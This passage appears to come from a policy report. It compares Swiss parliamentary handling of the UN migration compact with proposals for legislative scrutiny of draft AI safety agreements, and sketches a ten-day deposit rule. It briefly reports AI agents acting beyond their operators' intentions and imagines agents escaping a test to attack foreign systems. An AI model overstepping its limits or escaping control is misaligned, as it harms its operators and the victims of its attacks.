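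The compact contains ten guiding principles and 23 objectives for managing migration, with a list of optional measures under each objective. Every UN member except the United States approved the text in July 2018, according to Daily Sabah's *Switzerland delays final decision on UN migration pact* (2018). The compact is a legally non-binding framework for cooperation under its seventh paragraph, and it affirms each state's sovereign right to decide its own migration policy.

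### Asking the committees after deciding

The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, first discussed the compact on 14 September 2018. On 10 October it decided to approve the compact with a clarification, as it announced in *Federal Council approves the UN Global Compact for Migration* (2018). The foreign ministry then consulted the committees, three months after negotiators had settled the wording.

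The Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zum UNO-Migrationspakt*, the dispatch that submitted the compact to parliament in February 2021, explains this timing. The government has to consult the foreign affairs committees on the guidelines for a negotiating mandate when negotiations are significant. It gave its delegation no mandate because it judged that the compact did not meet the test of importance. The committees had still heard about the negotiations through annual reports on migration policy, and the government had consulted the foreign affairs committees on its UN priorities, which included the compact.

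That judgement on importance is hard to reconcile with the rest of the dispatch. The government warned that staying out would damage Switzerland's credibility and make it harder to work with countries such as Morocco, Tunisia and Nigeria. A government ordinance in force since 2016 makes a risk of isolation or damage to the country's reputation a sufficient reason to consult. When the foreign ministry approached the committees in October 2018, it used the legal provision for important plans.

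Switzerland had also been unusually involved in the negotiations. Its ambassador to the UN, Jürg Lauber, co-chaired them with his Mexican counterpart, while a separate delegation represented Swiss interests. The delegation obtained language on border protection, human trafficking and the return of migrants. The dispatch acknowledges that the compact has too little on internal security and on migrants' own duties. Members of parliament might have pressed for more on both if the government had consulted them in 2017, although the dispatch describes internal security as a polarising subject at the UN.

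### Parliament demands a vote

In September 2018, before the government announced its decision, Thomas Aeschi of the right-wing Swiss People's Party proposed a motion in the National Council, the lower house, to stop Switzerland from signing. A party colleague proposed the same in the Council of States, the upper house. They feared that the compact would eventually become part of international law and perhaps take precedence over the Swiss constitution.

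That October and November, the committees on political institutions in both houses and the foreign affairs committee of the Council of States instead proposed identical motions requiring the government to submit the decision on approving the compact to parliament. According to Ammann and Bovey (2024) in *Sélection d'article sur la politique suisse*, a University of Bern chronicle, the committees expected that parliament would later have to pass laws to carry out the compact, even though it was not binding.

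On 21 November 2018, the Swiss Federal Council said it would wait for the parliamentary debates before making its final decision, and would not attend the conference in Marrakesh where governments were to adopt the compact (*Federal Council postpones final decision on Global Compact for Migration*, 2018). It still maintained that the decision was its own, and asked parliament to reject the committees' motions because the constitution makes the government responsible for foreign affairs.

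Parliament passed them anyway, by 25 votes to 15 in the Council of States and 121 to 70 in the National Council. Both houses also rejected the motions to stop Switzerland from signing, by 22 votes to 14 and 104 to 90. At that point, a majority in each house wanted parliament to consider the compact but did not want to order the government not to sign it.

On 14 December the government agreed to prepare a decree for parliament by the end of 2019, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to submit Global Compact for Migration to Parliament* (2018). Five days later the UN General Assembly endorsed the compact by a large majority. Five countries voted against it, and Switzerland was one of 12 that abstained.

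The government handled the related UN global compact on refugees differently. On 7 December it decided to support that compact and only told the foreign ministry to inform the committees (Swiss Federal Council, *Global compact receives go-ahead from Federal Council*, 2018). That compact built on existing refugee law, so the government could more easily argue that it contained nothing new.

### Six years to a "no"

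The dispatch arrived more than a year late, with a draft decree in which parliament would have endorsed the compact's principles and objectives and supported Swiss approval. The government chose a type of decree that it may depart from if it gives reasons, and that voters cannot challenge in a referendum. It described this as a special procedure that set no precedent for other non-binding texts.

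In 2021 both houses of parliament suspended work on the decree to wait for a subcommittee that was studying parliament's role in non-binding agreements. The National Council voted for the suspension by 105 to 77, with the Social Democrats, Greens and Green Liberals opposed. Balthasar Glättli, a Green, accused the People's Party of supporting the delay because it had run out of arguments against the compact.

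By 2024 opinion in the Council of States had hardened against the compact. In June its foreign affairs committee advised against joining, according to bluewin's *Council of States committee does not want to join the UN migration* (2024). The majority saw no concrete advantage for Switzerland and thought the risk of legal repercussions outweighed any benefit. The full Council of States agreed, and by 12 December the National Council had too.

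According to The Swiss Times' *Parliament opposes Switzerland's accession to UN migration pact* (2024), the final decree only takes note of the compact's principles and supports Switzerland not agreeing to it. Members had reversed the position in the government's draft. The government still had the formal power to decide, but it had said for six years that it would wait for parliament's view, so ignoring that view would have been very difficult.

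The wait had disadvantages. The government reported in the dispatch that Switzerland had turned down several requests for cooperation with other countries because they were connected to the compact, although the projects served Swiss interests. Switzerland had also only observed the negotiations on arrangements for a forum to review progress, so it could not press for the forum to meet in Geneva, and the meetings went to New York. However, the government had met no serious criticism from other countries by then. It also found that no European state that had approved the compact had felt obliged to change its laws, which weakens the committees' original argument for a vote.

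### What the government was willing to change

The argument over non-binding texts began before the compact. In 2016 the National Council supported an initiative by Marco Romano, a Christian Democrat, to involve parliament in approving such texts if they required a change in Swiss law. The government amended its ordinance to define more clearly when it would consult parliament. The Council of States accepted this as sufficient and rejected the initiative in March 2017, but the compact exposed the weakness of that solution within two years.

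In November 2018 the foreign affairs committee of the Council of States asked for a report on the growing role of "soft law", meaning international standards of conduct that are not legally binding. The Swiss Federal Council replied in June 2019 with *Konsultation und Mitwirkung des Parlaments im Bereich von Soft Law*. It conceded that in some cases it had consulted committees too little or not at all, but blamed this on how it had applied the rules and concluded that no new law was necessary.

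The report gives several reasons why a text's importance is hard to judge in advance. A text may be politically sensitive at home even if it adds nothing internationally. The subject can matter more than the form; the government suspected that a similar compact on aviation safety would have caused much less trouble. Importance can also change over time. The international recommendations against money laundering began in 1989 as technical guidance but became a central instrument of American foreign policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A promise to share the results of AI tests could likewise look minor until a dangerous model appeared.

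The government considered six options and proposed three:

1. It would consult the committees more consistently under the existing test, including on texts of particular political relevance.
2. It would improve the lists of current negotiations that it already sent to committees each quarter.
3. Each department would brief its committees at least once a year on the non-binding texts it was preparing, and annual reports would cover such texts.

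The government did not propose adding "important political questions" to the ordinance as a separate ground for consultation, which would have addressed the compact directly. It also did not want to consult parliament on every text, because there were too many and the deadlines for responding were often short, so full participation would have limited Switzerland's ability to act abroad. The government agreed that the best time to involve parliament is at the start, when Switzerland has the most influence, but noted that nobody can say at that stage what the text will contain or what effect it will have.

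Many members wanted parliament to have more say. The two foreign affairs committees set up a joint subcommittee in early 2020. A new motion from Romano narrowly passed the National Council that spring, but the Council of States rejected it a year later, partly because the subcommittee was already working on the question. Année Politique Suisse's *Soft Law in Absprache mit dem Parlament* reports that Christian Levrat, a Social Democrat who spoke for the committee, found it slightly contradictory for parliament to ask the government how parliament should take part. In March 2021 Lukas Reimann of the People's Party went much further and proposed that every such text go to parliament and be open to a referendum, which the government opposed.

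The subcommittee commissioned an evaluation from parliament's audit unit, the Parlamentarische Verwaltungskontrolle. *Mitwirkung des Parlamentes im Bereich von Soft Law* (2021) found that the arrangements for involving parliament were only partly fit for purpose and that departments applied them unevenly. This finding supports the government's view that practice was at fault, but also suggests that relying on each department's judgement had not worked well.

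### The procedure since November 2024

On 27 November 2024, while parliament was finishing its work on the compact, the government issued the Swiss Federal Council's *Weisungen für die Umsetzung von Artikel 152 des Parlamentsgesetzes* (2024). These directives tell departments how to apply the existing law on informing and consulting parliament. For a non-binding text, the procedure works as follows:

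1. Departments add current negotiations and other structured international discussions to a list, which they update every quarter. The foreign ministry sends the list to the foreign affairs committees of both houses.
2. The minister in charge of the department judges whether a plan is important enough. If it is, the department asks the Federal Council to consult the committees.
3. The Federal Council takes its decision "subject to consultation", and the department must make this condition clear in public.
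4. If the committees have substantial reservations, the department brings the matter back to the Federal Council with a draft reply. If they have none, the decision becomes final.

For significant negotiations, the government must also consult the committees before it sets or changes the guidelines for the mandate. In urgent cases it may consult only the committees' chairs.

In the third step, the government's decision is provisional, and the government has to reconsider it if the committees object. This corrects the mistake of October 2018, when the government announced its approval as a decision already taken. The committees are still consulted late, since by then negotiators may have finished the text and the government has stated its preference.

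The committees' opinion on a non-binding text does not bind the government, which only has to reconsider and reply. By contrast, the directives require the government to give up a plan to apply a treaty provisionally, before parliament has approved it, if the responsible committees of both houses object.

If the committees request information or consultation, the government has to provide it. Without this right, the minister's control over the test of importance would be a serious weakness. In 2018 the committees on political institutions used the right to obtain a consultation on the compact. British committees have no equivalent. The American foreign affairs committees can obtain a finished text through a letter from a single senior member, but the Swiss right also applies before the government commits itself. The right's value depends on the quarterly list, since members cannot ask about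 negotiations they have not heard of. The directives also don't expressly require the government to hand over the draft.

### A vote in Berlin and a walkout in Brussels

The German government supported the compact and did not need the Bundestag's approval. Even so, on 29 November 2018 the Bundestag voted by 372 to 153, with 141 abstentions, for a resolution from the governing parties that welcomed the compact and emphasised that it was not legally binding. Members could not change the text by then, but they put their interpretation on record before Germany endorsed it, and the government went to Marrakesh with the support of a parliamentary majority. The process took a few weeks, compared with six years in Switzerland.

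In Belgium, Prime Minister Charles Michel had promised to support the compact, but the New Flemish Alliance, the largest party in his coalition, turned against it. The lower house voted in favour in early December, but the party still left the government, and Michel went to Marrakesh leading a minority cabinet. He resigned on 18 December. The dispute was mainly between coalition partners, so a better procedure for consulting parliament might not have prevented it. But if the parties had debated the compact during the negotiations, they would at least have discovered their disagreement before the prime minister made a promise abroad.

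### A correction or a campaign issue

Those who wanted parliament to have more influence saw the Swiss dispute as correcting a decision that the government had taken without it. The votes of November and December 2018 support this view, because both houses declined to forbid the compact outright and asked only for a proper examination. The government later admitted in its own report that it had not always consulted parliament as it should.

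Levrat, who supported the compact, told the Council of States in 2018 that Europe's far right was running an organised campaign against it. Ammann and Bovey write that the debates on parliament's rights quickly became a vote for or against the compact itself. Some of the confusion came from translation. The government complained that an unofficial German version translated "we commit" with a phrase that suggests an obligation, whereas the official French version described a political undertaking.

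Both accounts are partly right, and the late consultation probably made the campaign more effective. Nobody could amend the compact after July 2018, so members who disliked one passage could only accept or reject the whole text. Earlier consultation would have let moderate critics ask for changes, but it would also have given those who rejected any international framework on migration an extra year to campaign.

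Consultation does not turn every non-binding text into a campaign issue. The Swiss government supported the refugee compact in December 2018 without a similar dispute. Migration was already one of the most divisive subjects in Swiss politics. AI safety is less divisive but becoming more so, and a government could not count on an uncontroversial committee hearing.

### An AI declaration under the Swiss rules

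The directives will matter for AI if governments draft a declaration for the summit planned in Switzerland. The Swiss government joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, before the directives existed. Negotiations on a new declaration would belong on the quarterly list if they could affect Switzerland or were likely to interest the committees. The directives do not require the foreign ministry to publish the list, so people outside parliament cannot easily tell whether a declaration is on it.

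It is less certain whether the government would have to consult the committees without being asked. A declaration of general aims would require no change in Swiss law, and under the 2019 report a purely political statement of intent does not even count as soft law. But a failed summit could damage the host country's reputation, so the minister could reasonably treat the text as important. The case for consultation would be stronger if the declaration contained specific promises, for instance on testing frontier models.

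A host would probably do better to consult parliament on the mandate than to wait for the final draft. The committees could then say what they wanted Switzerland to achieve before other governments had agreed on any wording. If they raised reservations in the last week, the government would be asking dozens of guests to endorse a text that its own parliament had questioned. As with the compact, the government could separate the officials who chair the talks from the delegation that represents Switzerland, so that the committees' views went to the delegation.

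A memorandum with a single AI company would fit the Swiss rules less well, because they concern foreign policy and the government might regard an agreement with a developer as industrial policy. The 2019 report also suggests that agreements between two parties rarely set standards of conduct, since most only express political intentions. Much of what the British government signed with OpenAI would fit that description. A Swiss committee that wanted to see a draft would first have to find out that the memorandum existed, and then persuade the government that it concerned foreign policy.

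## Should drafts of AI safety commitments go to legislatures first?

Nobody appears to have publicly proposed that governments deposit drafts of AI agreements with a legislature before adopting them. Scholars have made general proposals about non-binding instruments that would cover some AI texts, and AI governance researchers have suggested ways to check commitments after adoption. Arguments for depositing AI drafts therefore have to come mostly from debates about treaties, and some of those arguments apply poorly to AI.

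### Proposals that come close

In *Treaty Scrutiny*, Hestermeyer and Horne (2024), lawyers who have advised House of Lords committees, proposed five reforms to the British system. They wanted a Commons vote on significant treaties, a sifting committee to handle the extra work, and a wider list of documents for Parliament to examine. According to the Hansard Society's *how should parliament scrutinise new treaties*, that list would include "certain Memoranda of Understanding". But they wrote mainly about trade, and the early involvement they sought was in examining the government's aims for a trade deal. CITP's *House of Lords International Agreements Committee inquiry on Review of treaty scrutiny* (2025), evidence from a trade policy research centre, also called for scrutiny of non-binding instruments in general.

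The suggestion closest to depositing drafts with the legislature before adoption came from Katja Ziegler, a law professor at the University of Leicester, in evidence to the International Agreements Committee's *Review of treaty scrutiny* (2025). For treaties that take effect on signature and so leave Parliament no time to examine them, she said that Parliament could vote on a draft, or that negotiators could initial the final text and sign it later. She did not extend these ideas to non-binding texts, which have the same problem.

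Writers on AI governance have paid more attention to whether companies keep their promises than to whether legislatures review drafts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a permanent secretariat for the AI summits, which could follow up with companies on their safety commitments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends security and governance audits of developers. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, from American courts' use of sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments. He considered the voluntary commitments the weakest in design but included them because, in practice, they govern the most capable systems. He acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement. If he is right that the commitments govern these systems, legislatures have good reason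 to care how governments write them.

### Importance, legal form and the number of texts

Arabella Lang of the Law Society, a former House of Commons official, told the International Agreements Committee that the government chooses an agreement's form, which determines how closely Parliament examines it. Nobody can challenge that choice. She wanted scrutiny to depend on the agreement's content instead. For example, Parliament gained 21 sitting days to examine the Rwanda policy only when ministers replaced a memorandum with a treaty.

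The form of a commitment still matters because it affects how long a mistake lasts. CPTPP, a Pacific trade treaty that Britain has joined, limits when governments can make technology companies disclose their source code. Emily Jones, a public policy professor at Oxford, told the International Agreements Committee that now that governments want to regulate AI, Britain would have to rely on the treaty's exceptions to demand such disclosure. If ministers had made the same promise in a memorandum, their successors could have dropped it. Lorand Bartels, a Cambridge law professor, added that many international cooperation agreements "mean absolutely nothing".

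Whether a draft goes to the legislature first should depend on its importance, and a non-binding text should have to be more important than a treaty to qualify. Bartels suggested asking whether an agreement requires a change in the law, but that test would miss the British AI memoranda, none of which needed legislation. Lang's list of treaties that deserve early attention is more useful here, because it includes those with significant political or financial implications and those that affect people's rights.

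Holger Hestermeyer preferred flexible indicators to fixed categories and wanted Parliament to judge a text's significance. He gave the Rwanda memorandum as an example of a text that mattered even though it was not binding. Bartels agreed that Parliament should be the judge and added that such cases are perhaps hard to predict. As early as 1924, Ponsonby told the Commons that the government "cannot take upon itself to decide what may be considered important or unimportant".

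Ministers object on practical grounds that there are too many texts to sift. This is a fair point about non-binding instruments as a whole, since Chapman did not know how many she had signed herself, but it is much weaker for AI. By March 2026 DSIT had memoranda with five AI companies, and most of the texts were short. Australia's parliament already sorts treaties into major, minor and technical ones, and Jones thought a group of clerks could sift texts for both Houses.

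Finding qualified staff would be harder. For a long time Lang was the only Commons official whose job description included treaty scrutiny. A committee examining an AI draft would also need someone who could explain what "priority access" to a model should involve. AISI has that expertise, but it is part of the government and benefits from many of these agreements. Bartels chairs the Trade and Agriculture Commission, an outside panel of experts that usually spends three months studying a signed trade deal before advising ministers and Parliament. He suggested similar panels for other subjects. An AI panel could help a committee, but it would have to give its advice within days.

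### Comments while the text can still change

The main argument for showing legislatures a draft is that members can rarely get a vague clause rewritten once ministers have signed, though they can still ask ministers to explain it.

But a legislature that sees only a finished draft may be too late to change it. Lord McDonald, who sat on the committee and had helped to make treaties as an official, said that the legislature's role was "neither clear nor welcome". He explained that by the end of a difficult negotiation, officials have a text they do not want anyone to touch, because any change means reopening it with the other side. His objection applies most strongly to a summit declaration with dozens of signatories, and less to an agreement with one company, because the government can propose a new sentence by email.

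For declarations, legislators would do better to comment on the government's aims before talks begin. Mario Mendez of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the European Parliament tells the Commission early what it wants from a trade agreement, and the Commission has to explain if it cannot get it. Ziegler thought governments might benefit too, because a parliament that has commented early is less likely to raise new objections at the end.

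Some supporters of scrutiny argue that it also helps negotiators. Lord Hannay, who once worked at the British embassy in Washington, recalled American officials telling him that Congress would never accept a particular term. Other countries had to take this seriously if they wanted a deal. Jones told the International Agreements Committee that British negotiators have no equivalent, and that they might welcome limits on what they could concede on controversial subjects.

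The American tactic works because Congress can refuse. Jones herself thought a final vote was what changed a government's behaviour. She said the Commission shared far more information with the European Parliament after it rejected an anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012. Prior deposit includes no vote, so a minister could tell Anthropic or OpenAI only that a committee would criticise a clause, and the company would know that the minister could sign anyway. Bartels thought Parliament could achieve a lot through greater transparency even without a veto, but that argument supports keeping members better informed and doesn't show that negotiators would be stronger.

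Legislators can also weaken a government's bargaining position. Lord Lilley argued in the March 2026 debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that Parliament had damaged the Brexit negotiations by taking away ministers' option of leaving without a deal. If a committee publicly urged ministers to secure access to a company's models, the company could ask for more in return. Mendez noted that a country's size affects how much it gains from citing its parliament, and Britain may need the leading American developers more than they need a memorandum with Britain. The bargaining argument therefore adds little to the case for deposit, except where a minister already wants a clause and would find a committee's support useful.

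### Later laws, and the companies that help write the text

Voluntary deals may delay legislation by letting ministers say that companies are already dealing with a problem. The best evidence is Senator Cantwell's remark that Democrats had been willing to talk before Trump's order of June 2026. But Congress had already failed for years before the order to pass an AI safety law. No study has shown how much sooner a law would have passed without a voluntary deal.

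There is better evidence that such deals shape the laws that follow. California and the EU both now rely on the kind of safety framework that companies promised at Seoul. Governments can reasonably present this as a benefit, since legislators can see how a commitment works before they make it compulsory. But legislators then start from a document that companies and ministers designed. They therefore have reason to ask, before ministers sign, whether the text is meant to prepare for a bill or replace one. A public statement could answer that, so the need for an answer does not by itself justify giving legislators a draft.

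A related complaint is that developers help write these texts while legislators do not see them. *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles* (Bicer, 2026) cites reports that Labour ministers held more than 200 meetings with Silicon Valley firms in less than two years. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, although he is not allowed to lobby the government for Anthropic. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, fears that companies are hiring former senior politicians to weaken regulation.

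Ministers can fairly reply that they are members of Parliament and accountable to it, that they cannot negotiate with a company without meeting it, and that the number of meetings doesn't show what was discussed. But by the time a minister signs a memorandum, the company has read and approved every line. Showing the agreed draft to a committee in confidence would therefore not reveal the government's negotiating position to the company. This removes one of the usual reasons for keeping legislators out, at least in the final days before signing.

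Public opinion probably favours earlier scrutiny. Lang cited research with citizens' assemblies in which 96% of participants agreed that Parliament should be able to fully scrutinise significant new policies before the government decides. The statement they agreed with did not mention AI, confidentiality or delay, so it is only a general guide.

### When governments need to act within days

AI developers can discover a serious danger and need a government's help within days. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the Commons in September that AI agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. AISI's tests had also found that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. A procedure that delayed an agreement to exchange warnings could do real harm. Ten sitting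 days can take well over a month if a recess intervenes.

Most AI commitments have not been this urgent. DSIT had run no trials under the OpenAI memorandum seven months after announcing it, so it could have waited another two weeks before signing. Deadlines often come from a summit or a state visit, and governments know those dates in advance.

A scrutiny requirement can include an exception for emergencies. Under section 22 of the CRaG Act, ministers can skip the usual procedure in exceptional cases. Hestermeyer and Horne record that ministers first used this power in July 2022, after twelve years without it, to ratify the accession of Sweden and Finland to NATO. They cited "unprecedented international security circumstances" and support from all main parties. But separate laws had disapplied the Act for the two main Brexit agreements, and under the EU scrutiny reserve ministers went ahead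 before scrutiny was complete dozens of times in most years. Mendez recommended requiring the government to give its reasons. For AI, the exception should cover dangers but not diplomatic timetables.

### Secrets that a draft might reveal

A draft might describe a weakness in a model, a method of testing for dangerous abilities, or an unannounced product. Legislators might leak these details. Even without a leak, an AI company may be reluctant to let politicians read its plans.

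Other legislatures manage comparable risks. According to Lang, the Norwegian government confidentially discusses important foreign affairs and defence decisions with a parliamentary committee before making them. Jones told the International Agreements Committee that members of the US Congress and their advisers can get security clearance to read trade texts during negotiations, as can some businesses. If companies can read a trade agreement before it is signed, it is hard to argue that elected members should never be allowed to.

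The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has suggested a similar arrangement for a related AI subject, a strategy on which technologies Britain should be able to provide for itself. It wanted ministers to publish the strategy and rejected the claim that this would threaten national security. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* reports that the committee would accept ministers sharing sensitive parts in confidence with the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies. That committee could also receive drafts of AI safety commitments, though its members may know less about AI companies than those on the science committee.

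The published British memoranda contain few obvious secrets. The more sensitive details are probably in the separate arrangements for testing models. Ministers could easily accept a deposit rule that covered only the memoranda, but it would leave out what a safety committee most wants to know. If the rule also covered the testing arrangements, members would need secure access and could tell the public very little about what they read.

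### Developers who might walk away

British ministers depend on companies' goodwill because AISI has no general legal right to examine a model before release. Its work with OpenAI and Anthropic has nonetheless led the companies to fix dozens of vulnerabilities. A developer that found parliamentary scrutiny too troublesome could refuse to sign a commitment, or agree something informally by telephone instead. The science committee's own warnings support this concern. Wired-Gov's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* reports that the committee thought Britain risked losing access to critical technology at the whim of its partners, and pointed to recent American restrictions on some AI models.

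Bartels said that when Congress objects to an agreement, the American government can sometimes save it with side letters. An AI company and a minister could get around Parliament in a similar way by publishing a bland memorandum and putting the important promises in an exchange of emails, which would leave Parliament knowing less than it does now.

Companies also want things from governments, including contracts, data centre sites and a reputation for taking safety seriously. Google DeepMind signed its memorandum despite a full page of limits on it. No developer is known to have withdrawn from an agreement because legislators asked to see it, but this is weak evidence, since no legislature is known to have asked before signature. A government could reduce the risk by telling companies about the procedure when talks begin, and ministers could confirm to the committee that there are no side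 letters. A determined minister and company could still avoid written records altogether.

### Whether foreign relations belong to ministers

In the March debate, Lord Callanan said that moving power over foreign policy from ministers to Parliament would be unworkable. Baroness Lawlor, a Conservative member of the committee, agreed that treaty-making should remain with ministers, who answer to voters at elections. She cited the 2019 election, arguing that Parliament had been out of touch with voters over Brexit and that voters had settled the dispute.

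Lord Norton, a constitutional scholar and Conservative peer, said instead that ministers should negotiate treaties but Parliament should decide whether to approve them. Prior deposit would give Parliament less power than he proposed, because ministers could still sign a text even if a committee objected. The constitutional objection would be much stronger against a veto, or against a long statutory wait like the one in the Iran review.

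The objection hardly applies to agreements with companies. Computer Weekly's *Science, Innovation and Technology committee chair questions UK’s tech sovereignty approach* reports that Narayan's April 2026 letter to Onwurah described global technology companies as private businesses that "do not possess sovereign authority". If so, a memorandum with OpenAI is domestic policy, and ministers cannot rely on their special freedom in foreign affairs to keep it from Parliament. They can still rely on it for agreements between governments, where even non-binding advice can become politically difficult to ignore, as the Swiss government found with the migration compact.

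### Weak promises and the questions members can already ask

A committee's review might make a poor agreement look better than it is. If members had ten days to examine a vague memorandum and raised no objection, ministers could say that Parliament had examined it, and a company could repeat this to customers. According to Ziegler, early involvement makes later objections less likely, which helps ministers but should worry members. A committee with too little time or expertise would be safer not examining a draft than appearing to approve it.

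Members can partly avoid this by saying what a text leaves out. In a two-page opinion on the Seoul commitments, they could have explained that companies would choose their own thresholds and could change their approach later. The public would then have had a more accurate account than ministers gave in their announcement. A deposit rule should also state that silence does not mean approval, although ministers and companies may still present it that way.

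Members already have other ways to hold ministers to account. In October 2026, Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, asked whether the Lords' procedures were keeping up with AI and whether the House would try a regular question session on it. Lord Ponsonby of Shulbrede, the Senior Deputy Speaker, replied on 14 October that peers could already use topical, urgent and written questions. According to the UK Parliament record, the committee responsible for procedure had no plans for a regular session on AI but was open to proposals.

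Committees use these powers. In September 2025 the Commons Treasury Committee wrote to six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, about AI in financial services, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft UK, Meta asked about AI use in finance* (2025). The Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Narayan soon after he returned from the New Delhi summit. It could ask him what governments had agreed there, but it was too late to affect the wording.

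Hearings and questions can achieve most of what supporters of deposit want, provided that members know a negotiation is taking place. A minister could send a committee a short letter saying that talks with a company have begun and what the government hopes to achieve. This would take less work than a deposit procedure and raise fewer concerns about secrecy. But members would still have to guess at the wording, and what a company has promised can depend on whether the text says "will" or "may include".

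### An illustration: ten sitting days with a draft

The following rule is an illustration, not an existing proposal. It is written for Parliament to adopt by resolution, as Parliament did with the EU scrutiny reserve.

1. The rule covers any written text on frontier AI that a minister or government agency plans to sign or publicly endorse, if the text meets a significance threshold. It does so if it concerns access to models or technical information about them, offers a company public data or money, or sets terms for handling dangerous incidents. It also qualifies if ministers expect to cite it as a reason not to legislate.
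2. The minister deposits the draft with one committee, explains its purpose on a single page, and confirms that there are no side agreements. The committee can also ask for a text that the minister considers insignificant.
3. Members and their advisers have ten sitting days to read the draft in confidence. They may publish their opinion, but not the text.
4. The minister replies in writing and may then sign, even if the committee objects.
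5. In an emergency, the minister may sign at once. The minister must then send the committee the text and the reasons within five sitting days, and the commitment lapses after 60 days unless it goes through the ordinary procedure.

The lapse would be hard to include in a treaty procedure, but it suits non-binding texts because a government can withdraw from them at any time. It also gives ministers a reason not to call an ordinary agreement urgent.

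| Text | What the rule catches | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum with one company | Loose wording on data, model access and safety research | Two to three weeks, or longer over a recess | Later contracts and informal promises |
| Accord signed by several developers | Missing deadlines and undefined terms | Possibly months, if the legislature is away | Promises that companies announce without the government |
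| Urgent agreement to share incident reports | The terms, once in force, and the reasons for urgency | None | Telephone agreements and the first exchanges of information |

The OpenAI memorandum of July 2025 is a good test of the threshold. Because the work only "may include" sharing technical information with AISI, a minister could have argued that the text promised nothing significant. The committee could then have used its right to ask for the text, but only if members knew it existed. To sign on 21 July, ministers would have had to deposit the draft in early July. If the wording had not been ready until mid-July, the summer recess would probably have delayed signature until September. But members could have asked before signature for the limits on data and spending that Narayan gave them only on 17 September.

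The rule would not apply to the NVIDIA memorandum on telecommunications research, because that memorandum doesn't concern frontier AI. It would apply to AISI's separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind, because the rule includes government agencies. The rule would also need to cover more than memoranda. Wang and colleagues describe a voluntary code for generative AI that the Canadian government introduced in 2023, and a British equivalent could affect more companies than any memorandum.

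An accord signed by several developers is harder to accommodate. If Congress had had a similar rule when Trump and six companies adopted the White House accord on 29 September 2026, ten sitting days would have delayed the signing until at least mid-November, because the House was in recess until early that month. Trump would probably have called the accord urgent, signed it that day and sent the text to a committee after the recess. Counting ordinary days during a recess would shorten the wait, but members would have to be willing to read the draft away from Washington.

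A committee that saw the accord in time could have asked for a deadline for appointing auditors. But with six companies involved, one change might have led others to ask for changes too, so the committee would have had to choose its requests carefully. The companies could also have avoided the rule by publishing the accord themselves and meeting the president afterwards, because the rule would apply only if he endorsed the accord.

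The third case is a hypothetical one in which AI agents escape from a test in Britain and begin attacking systems in two other countries. Within 48 hours, the three governments and the developer agree in writing to exchange logs and warn one another about further attacks. The minister signs at once and the cooperation starts. The committee receives the text within five sitting days and can check whether the developer must keep reporting after the attack ends, who may see the logs, and whether the agreement protects the victims' data.

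The 60-day limit gives the governments time to deal with the emergency and then deposit a permanent version. If they still need the original agreement as the limit approaches, the minister must start the ordinary procedure early enough to allow for a recess, or cooperation could stop unnecessarily. The committee might also learn that engineers had shared the most useful information by telephone before anyone wrote the agreement, and no deposit rule could have let members scrutinise those calls in advance.
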